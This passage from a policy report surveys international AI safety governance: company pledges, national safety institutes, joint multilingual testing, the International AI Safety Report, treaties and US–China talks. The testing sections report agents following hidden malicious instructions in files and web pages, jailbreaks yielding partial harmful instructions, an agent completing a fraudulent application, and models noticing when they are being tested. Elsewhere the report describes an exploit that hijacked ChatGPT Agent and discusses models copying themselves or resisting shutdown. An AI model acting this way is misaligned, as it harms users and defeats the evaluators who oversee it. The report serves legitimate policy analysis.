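The argument for such exceptions is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one without making the world any safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But when several companies measure their risk against one another, the first to lower its standards can also lower everyone else's. Meta's threshold, for instance, applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a rival's reckless release could make Meta's own model acceptable. Both arguments support a common limit that no single company can change, which governments would have to set.

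### Usage data and language tests in New Delhi

The next company pledge at a summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, did not address such limits. India's IT minister announced it on 19 February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The five foreign companies had all signed the Seoul pledge.

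The two commitments are titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" in IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*. Under the first, according to Nolan, companies agreed to analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. The Indian ministry, quoted by Global Government Forum, describes it more loosely, saying participants will "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity. The ministry's version is harder to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has published usage data, but almost any research would count as generating evidence.

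The second commitment is to test how well models work in different languages and cultural settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed it as the first of its kind and a clear requirement, "albeit nonbinding". It addresses a problem for people whose languages developers have neglected. However, companies keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies" (Construction World, *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*), so their results may be hard to compare.

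Nolan's article lists these two commitments under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but neither requires a company to look for severe risks or to hold back a model. They could still be useful to governments, because officials who want to know which jobs AI is changing need data that only the developers have, and the Seoul pledge did not provide any.

### The Paris Call

Severe risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting, separate from the summits, of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Governments and companies both signed the resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Seoul pledge as groundwork.

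The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted Sakana AI.

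Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the lists of signatories. Mistral signed, although it had published no safety framework when Stelling and colleagues made their count.

The developers' firmest promise is to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. The Seoul pledge had no equivalent. But the companies did not commit to using them in any particular situation.

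Most of the other promises leave more room:

- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- All signatories will comply strictly with "rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Where an authority has set none, there is nothing to comply with.
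- They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public collection, which "could" include test methods and results.
- They commit to early warning systems in general, but on alerts about serious incidents they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, with protection from retaliation.

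None of these has a deadline, and the signatories set no common limit on risk. They only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. SaferAI and LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still supported it.

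The Call improves on the Seoul pledge by addressing internal use, since a model can do damage before its developer releases it. But it is weaker on thresholds. In 2024, 16 companies promised to define a level of risk at which they would stop, whereas the 2026 signatories promised to work on a framework.

Although Google was absent, within a month it had signed a different pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. These ten points on "human-centred" AI followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other signatories.

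### Whether the pledges led to laws or delayed them

Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledge in 2024 but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. Some lawmakers have since followed the pledge with requirements. Companies that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and California requires large developers to publish one.

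The EU agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge did not bring about the law itself. But it helped establish published safety frameworks, which lawmakers then asked for. Companies would find it difficult to argue that such a framework is impractical when they and their main competitors have already written one. The pledge also gave the Midas Project and SaferAI something to grade, and legislators could see from the results where voluntary promises were failing.

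Britain offers some evidence for the opposite view. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, as reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let the government test models before release, and Politico had reported that three had yet to do so. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Ministers could point to a signed pledge instead of a bill. But the next government's wish to stay close to Washington better explains the lack of a bill than the pledge does.

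A more convincing criticism is that some laws have the same main weakness as the pledge. California's law, for example, also lets companies decide how much to promise, and Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's code reduces this problem by setting criteria for the framework, though a company can decline to sign the code and show in another way that it complies with the act.

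The pledges seem to have done more to prepare for legislation than to delay it, mainly because they gave willing lawmakers a model to copy and no government is known to have dropped a bill because of them. They were a poor substitute for law where none followed. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed in Seoul, and Google and Meta could ignore the Paris Call, but all four have to follow the EU's AI Act if they put a new general-purpose model on the European market.

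## The institutes and scientific reports that the summits produced

A company's pledge to test its models is more credible when outsiders can test them too. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to do such testing around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Both institutes still exist, although the governments that founded them have left office. Governments at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI.

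### The British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Eastern Eye reported that critics feared it would slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is part of the technology ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute says it has £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

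The staff test leading models before and after release. They study how much models help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade the people overseeing it. Before release, they can test only the models that developers choose to share, and they cannot block a model's release.

When UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they also narrowed its remit. The institute stopped researching bias and freedom of speech to concentrate on the most serious risks, DIGIT reported. People who worry mainly about unfair decisions by AI lost a government body that studied the problem, but the change left the Bletchley Park agenda largely intact.

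### The American centre

The Biden administration put its AI safety institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). In May he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). After Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

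The centre's remit changed more than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs staff towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its examples do not include loss of human control, which the British institute researches. The centre must also assess "adversary" systems and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore tests the models of American companies whose interests it also defends abroad.

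Its access to models has nevertheless grown. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026 (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The two older agreements continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)). This matters because when a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals.

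The centre has few resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political pressure could soften its findings, while others hope closeness to the president will bring more money.

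The centre still publishes some work, although the same report says that it has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. A NIST publications list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. But guidance and Chinese models are safer subjects for the centre than the products of the American companies that give it access.

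### Joint tests by the international network

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are not members.

The network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with standard questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to slides from Korea AISI, testing in several languages was feasible, but the institutes needed to align their methods.

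Singapore led the second, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

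In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller 23%, compared with best results of about 99% in the earlier conversational test.

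Agents could score low without doing harm, because refusing a harmless request, and sometimes being unable to finish one, also counted as a failure. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks broke down during execution. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, and Seah and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a way to improve methods.

The lessons about method are probably more reliable than the pass rates. The institutes had two other AI models grade the agents' behaviour, and these disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language. The AI graders were usually more lenient, so an institute that automates its grading to keep up with new releases would miss some unsafe behaviour. A few agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation, and one agent completed a fraudulent application while advising the user to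 run such simulations responsibly.

Taking part in a joint test does not enable every institute to repeat it alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling answers to designing tasks on fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. In the third exercise, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues class it as running tests that others had designed.

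The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. It stayed in the network, however. American officials attended the directors' meeting in July 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), and hosted the next one in San Diego that December. At the San Diego meeting, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST wrote in its account of the meeting that the emerging consensus reflected many of the American centre's existing efforts.

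By late 2026 the network was mainly writing guidance. In November, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published joint exercises, the last from 16 months earlier. Members met in Seoul in the summer and completed their first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how independent evaluators can choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to show the full extent of its abilities. Governments have therefore at least partly kept the promise ministers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write testing guidelines together, which had no deadline.

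### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and its secretariat is at the British institute. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

Ninety-six experts contributed to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Independent researchers wrote the text from existing studies and had full discretion over its content. The advisory panel, senior academics, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts. Governments have more say over the UN climate panel's reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

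The 2025 International AI Safety Report sorted the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, were already well established. Experts disagreed about others, especially loss of control, which some thought implausible and others thought likely enough to deserve serious attention. The report found that every available safeguard had limits. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules based on early evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave no time to prepare.

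The 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable models, which had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This is a particular problem for the institutes, whose main job is testing models before release.

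Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report recommends policies. The report summarises evidence and leaves the choices to governments, which disagree about regulation far more than their scientists disagree about test results. Recommending laws would probably have lost the report some of its backers. Even without such recommendations, the United States declined to support the second edition, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to TIME. The format also makes the report easy to ignore, because no government has to say what it will do about the findings. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

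### What these bodies can compel

| Body | How it gets access to models | What it can do about a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | By agreement | Warn the developer and ministers |
| American CAISSI | By agreement | Warn the developer and other agencies |
| EU AI Office | By right, under the AI Act | Investigate; the Commission can fine the developer or order the model's withdrawal |
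| International network | Through its members | Publish methods and results |
| International AI Safety Report | None; relies on existing research | Inform governments |

Access by agreement can work well when a company wants the help. OpenAI gave an example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The American centre found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse, and its reports also led to changes. OpenAI benefits from advertising its cooperation,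 but its account is specific about what the testers found and what the company did.

The institutes can do little when a company is less willing. Google confirmed to TIME that it gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, but the company said it was honouring its commitments. The pledge let companies judge when outside evaluation was appropriate, so neither the institute nor the parliamentarians could insist on access before release.

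Testers can assess open-weight models without the developer's permission, and the American centre has assessed several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But by then anyone can download the models, and they cannot be recalled if the tests find a danger.

Of the network members in the table, only the EU's AI Office has a legal right of access to models. It can demand access to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and a developer that refuses can be fined. But a company doesn't need the office's approval to release a model.

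In the United States, officials outside the testing centre hold the power to stop a model, as the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic showed. Under the voluntary framework for early access, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider would catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, though their advice would not bind the agencies either.

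## What the strategies and summits leave open

The strategies and summits leave seven matters open. Governments never raised some of them in a summit declaration, raised others without agreeing to act, and deliberately kept a few out. One of the seven is the power to order a developer in another country to stop building a dangerous model. No institution has that power, though the EU can order such a model off its own market.

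| Matter | In the summit declarations | Status | Closest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what companies may build | Ministers in Seoul hoped to propose risk thresholds | Raised, no limit set | Companies' own thresholds |
| Power to halt a project abroad | Nothing | Never raised | EU withdrawal orders; American export controls |
| Inspection and verification | Shared testing methods, no inspectors | Testing raised without a duty; inspection never raised | The EU AI Office's right of access |
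| Military and intelligence use | Nothing | Deliberately excluded from neighbouring laws and UN texts | Separate voluntary declarations |
| Shared plan for an AI emergency | Monitoring incidents, as an option | Raised, no plan made | A US–China channel for AI incidents |
| Compensation for harm | Nothing | Never raised | National courts; EU product liability rules |
| Consequences for a broken promise | New Delhi initiatives labelled voluntary | Never raised at first, then excluded | Fines on companies, none on governments |

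### Limits, shutdowns and inspections

At the Seoul summit, governments came closest to limiting what companies may build, but they never adopted the thresholds that ministers had in mind. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but doesn't cap how capable a model may be. Campaigners want much stricter limits. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a public declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It also calls for a ban on systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Governments could adopt the second ban more easily, because testers already look for some of these abilities, while nobody has defined how much scientific agreement would be enough to lift the first.

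All existing powers to stop a model are limited by jurisdiction. If the European Commission orders a model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer can still train it and use it elsewhere. The American export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline everywhere, but only because Anthropic is an American company. To stop a foreign laboratory's model, the US government would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or restrictions on chip supply.

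Small countries have fewer fallback options. Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, separate from the main series. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed there that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and called this "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The switch would protect Barbadian banks and ministries from a product they had bought, but not from a model that attacked them from a server abroad.

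Inspection is different from the testing that governments discussed at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure and count nuclear material to check that a country is not diverting it to weapons. An AI inspector would need to count the chips in a data centre, establish what they had been running and test the resulting model, and nobody does this job internationally. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the Security Council on 24 November for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods would help two institutes agree on how dangerous a model is, but they would not show whether a government had kept a promise to restrain its own laboratories.

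### Military use, emergencies and compensation

Governments have deliberately left out military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN General Assembly limited its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, to the "non-military domain". During the Paris summit, France promoted a separate declaration on human control of weapons that use AI. Yet some national strategies promote military AI. America's AI Action Plan, for example, includes measures to speed up the Defense Department's adoption of AI.

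Discussing military AI separately makes agreement easier, since armies don't want to describe their best systems to 90 governments. However, the same model can write software for a bank and pick targets for an air force. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring. He called for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

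Emergency planning is less sensitive, but governments have not written a joint plan. If a model escaped its developer's control and spread to servers in several countries, officials would have to work out during the crisis who could switch those servers off. Leaders in Seoul wrote that their cooperation "may include" monitoring incidents, and the Paris Call's signatories only recognised the value of better reporting. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant partly for sharing information about significant incidents (UN News, 2025), but it meets once a year.

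The declarations also leave open who pays for damage caused by AI. Mottley thought that if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, the company behind it should pay, allAfrica reported. Today the bank would probably have to sue in a foreign court. The gap in the EU is partly deliberate, because the Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, that comes onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under them, so even a European bank could not use them.

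The earlier declarations set out no consequences for governments that break their promises, and the New Delhi text explicitly describes its initiatives as voluntary.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have negotiated one binding international treaty devoted to AI, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

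A country that ratifies the convention must:

- make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- give people an effective remedy when an AI system violates their rights, and enough information to contest a decision that relied on it;
- identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to those values, and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with them;
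- set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that.

The duties are looser for companies acting on their own account. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations to them directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so its ratification changes little for a company that already follows the act.

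The convention's exemptions are broad. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, if those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A laboratory's most dangerous model could therefore fall outside the treaty as long as it stayed internal, which is also when outsiders know least about it.

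The convention does not yet bind anyone. Twenty countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, have signed it, as has the EU, but China and India have not. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

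The convention needs ratification by five parties, including three member countries of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect at the start of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories, including three member countries, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention could not apply before April 2027.

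Once in force, the treaty would address remedies and require governments to explain their actions to one another. It provides for no inspectors or fines, and parties are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. This is typical of human rights treaties that have no court of their own. It may be most useful in countries without an AI law, where ratification would require the government to have some rules. It is poorly suited to frontier AI because its drafters were mainly concerned with AI decisions that affect people's rights, not with weapons or loss of control.

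### What the UN has added

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a UN advisory body, proposed much of the current structure for international AI governance. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries. It warned that poor coordination could split the world into incompatible systems of rules, and that rules would have to apply worldwide to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety. The report discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one immediately.

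In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy with companies and researchers. The panel reports to the dialogue every year. At the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, it presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, a gain in representation that the summits for frontier developers and their host governments could not have offered.

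The dialogue cannot make rules, however. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* suggested that the dialogue work towards a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to start on something similar.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviors of AI, with strong enforcement. Its examples included putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Governments have not agreed on a list of bans, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

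In Bridgetown, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not implement it alone. Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. His proposals would cover inspection more fully than any summit declaration, but they did not include compensation, penalties for governments or a power to halt development.

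Guterres's call has a deadline and a fairly clear product, but no government has promised to deliver it. He cannot require member states to negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to keep up the pressure. The wording of the call also varies. According to the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica, he called from Bridgetown for countries to "begin discussions", which they could do by November 2027 without having a framework.

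The summit's written outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' ability to build and test AI. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. President Emmanuel Macron made the strongest suggestion, arguing in a video message that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter a market. The Paris Call is voluntary, and rejecting its principles would have this consequence only if governments wrote the condition into law.

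The American president is a serious obstacle to any global AI framework. On 19 November, four days before the Bridgetown summit, Donald Trump told leaders of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### What the United States and China have put in writing

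Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. He and President Xi Jinping met three times between January and late November 2026, and AI was on the agenda at the last two, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen. A written list of results includes some of what officials described afterwards, but the rest comes from only one side.

| Point | In a written list of agreed results? | Other accounts |
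|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, September | The White House also announced it |
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes, September | Both governments announced it |
| AI must always remain under human control | No | China's report of what Xi said in Shenzhen |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | No | News reports from Shenzhen |
| Humans involved in military decisions | No | A television interview with the US treasury secretary |

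Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's list of results from the September summit, covers the dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences. It gives a date only for the next exchange of views, in November 2026, and does not define an incident or name the offices at either end of the channel. The White House also said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

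The results from Shenzhen are less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set up guardrails, but China's official account, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not record Trump's agreement or a session of the new dialogue.

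The most important claim is also the least well documented. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said in the same interview that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second could allow the drone to choose without a human once a general had launched the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in every decision but may have little control over any of them.

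Leaders can do better than this even on military subjects. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts. Trump and Xi could do the same for other military decisions when they meet again in Miami in mid-December. They would still have no way to check each other's compliance, and mutual inspection looks unlikely while the United States is trying to limit China's access to computing power. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

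### Whether vague promises are worth having

Diplomats have a reasonable argument for vague, voluntary texts like the New Delhi Declaration. More countries will sign them, governments can agree on them faster, and they can still apply as the technology changes. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that governments will keep such promises or use them as a first step towards stricter ones.

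The claim about signatories has good support. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, including the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. Only 20 countries have signed the Council of Europe's convention, and none of them has ratified it. But the number of signatures matters little for frontier AI, because a few governments have authority over the main developers. A firm agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the danger than a vague one among all other countries.

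A binding treaty can also attract wide support if staying out is expensive. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and richer members later paid poorer ones to comply. Every country eventually joined. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call would use similar pressure.

Voluntary texts are quicker to agree than treaties. The convention is still not in force 27 months after it opened for signature, while summit organisers have typically produced a declaration within a year. Sometimes that speed matters a great deal. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev made matching promises about eight days later. A treaty would have taken years. The two sides removed thousands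 of weapons, but they had arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that they could not confirm whether Russia had kept all its pledges.

Bush and Gorbachev said what they would withdraw. When governments sign a text without specific actions, as they did on risk thresholds in Seoul, they reach a signature sooner but still have to agree on what to do.

The argument about technical change is the weakest. Negotiators can write a lasting duty into a treaty and put technical details, such as the measure of a dangerous model, in an annex that is easier to amend. A measure fixed in the treaty itself could be out of date before the treaty took effect. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and the European Commission can update the computing threshold in the AI Act. The New Delhi Declaration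 contains no rules that could be updated in this way.

In other fields, governments have a mixed record of keeping promises that nobody can enforce. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea declared that they would roughly halve the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching its vulnerable areas between 1985 and 1995. Most met the target for phosphorus, much of which came from sewage works and detergents, but largely missed it for nitrogen, which came mainly from farms. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for poorer ones by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first did so in 2022. Both promises had a number and a date, so everyone could see how far governments fell short. The main AI summit declarations contain almost nothing that can be measured this way.

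Making a promise binding does not guarantee better results, so legal status alone is not enough to judge an AI agreement by. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties more effective. This finding counts against the Council of Europe's convention, which provides for reporting but not penalties.

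Voluntary texts can still be a useful start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding law on them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). That would require each text to be somewhat firmer than the last, but the summit declarations have become weaker on safety since 2024. Analysts had expected little from the New Delhi summit, partly because of the vague promises made at the previous three (The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*).

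Voluntary agreements are therefore much easier to defend than vague ones. A government that will not accept a treaty could still promise to deliver something specific by a set date and let outsiders publicly review its progress. The 16 companies in Seoul agreed, without any legal obligation, to publish a document by a deadline, and the governments that hosted them could have made the same kind of commitment.

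## What officials count as a saving

National strategies often estimate how much AI could save the public sector, while the summit declarations do not. Sweden's government wrote of potential savings of several billion kronor a year, and British ministers have put the potential savings from AI and other digital technology at £45 billion a year. Such totals can include staff time, avoided purchases and prevented fraud as well as money that a finance ministry could take back.

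Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, has published definitions that distinguish between types of saving. Its *Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) covers how departments track and report savings, and its *Green Book* (2026) covers how they appraise a project before approving it. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) covers how officials put a value on digital projects.

### Four kinds of saving

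| Kind | What changes | Example | Does spending fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
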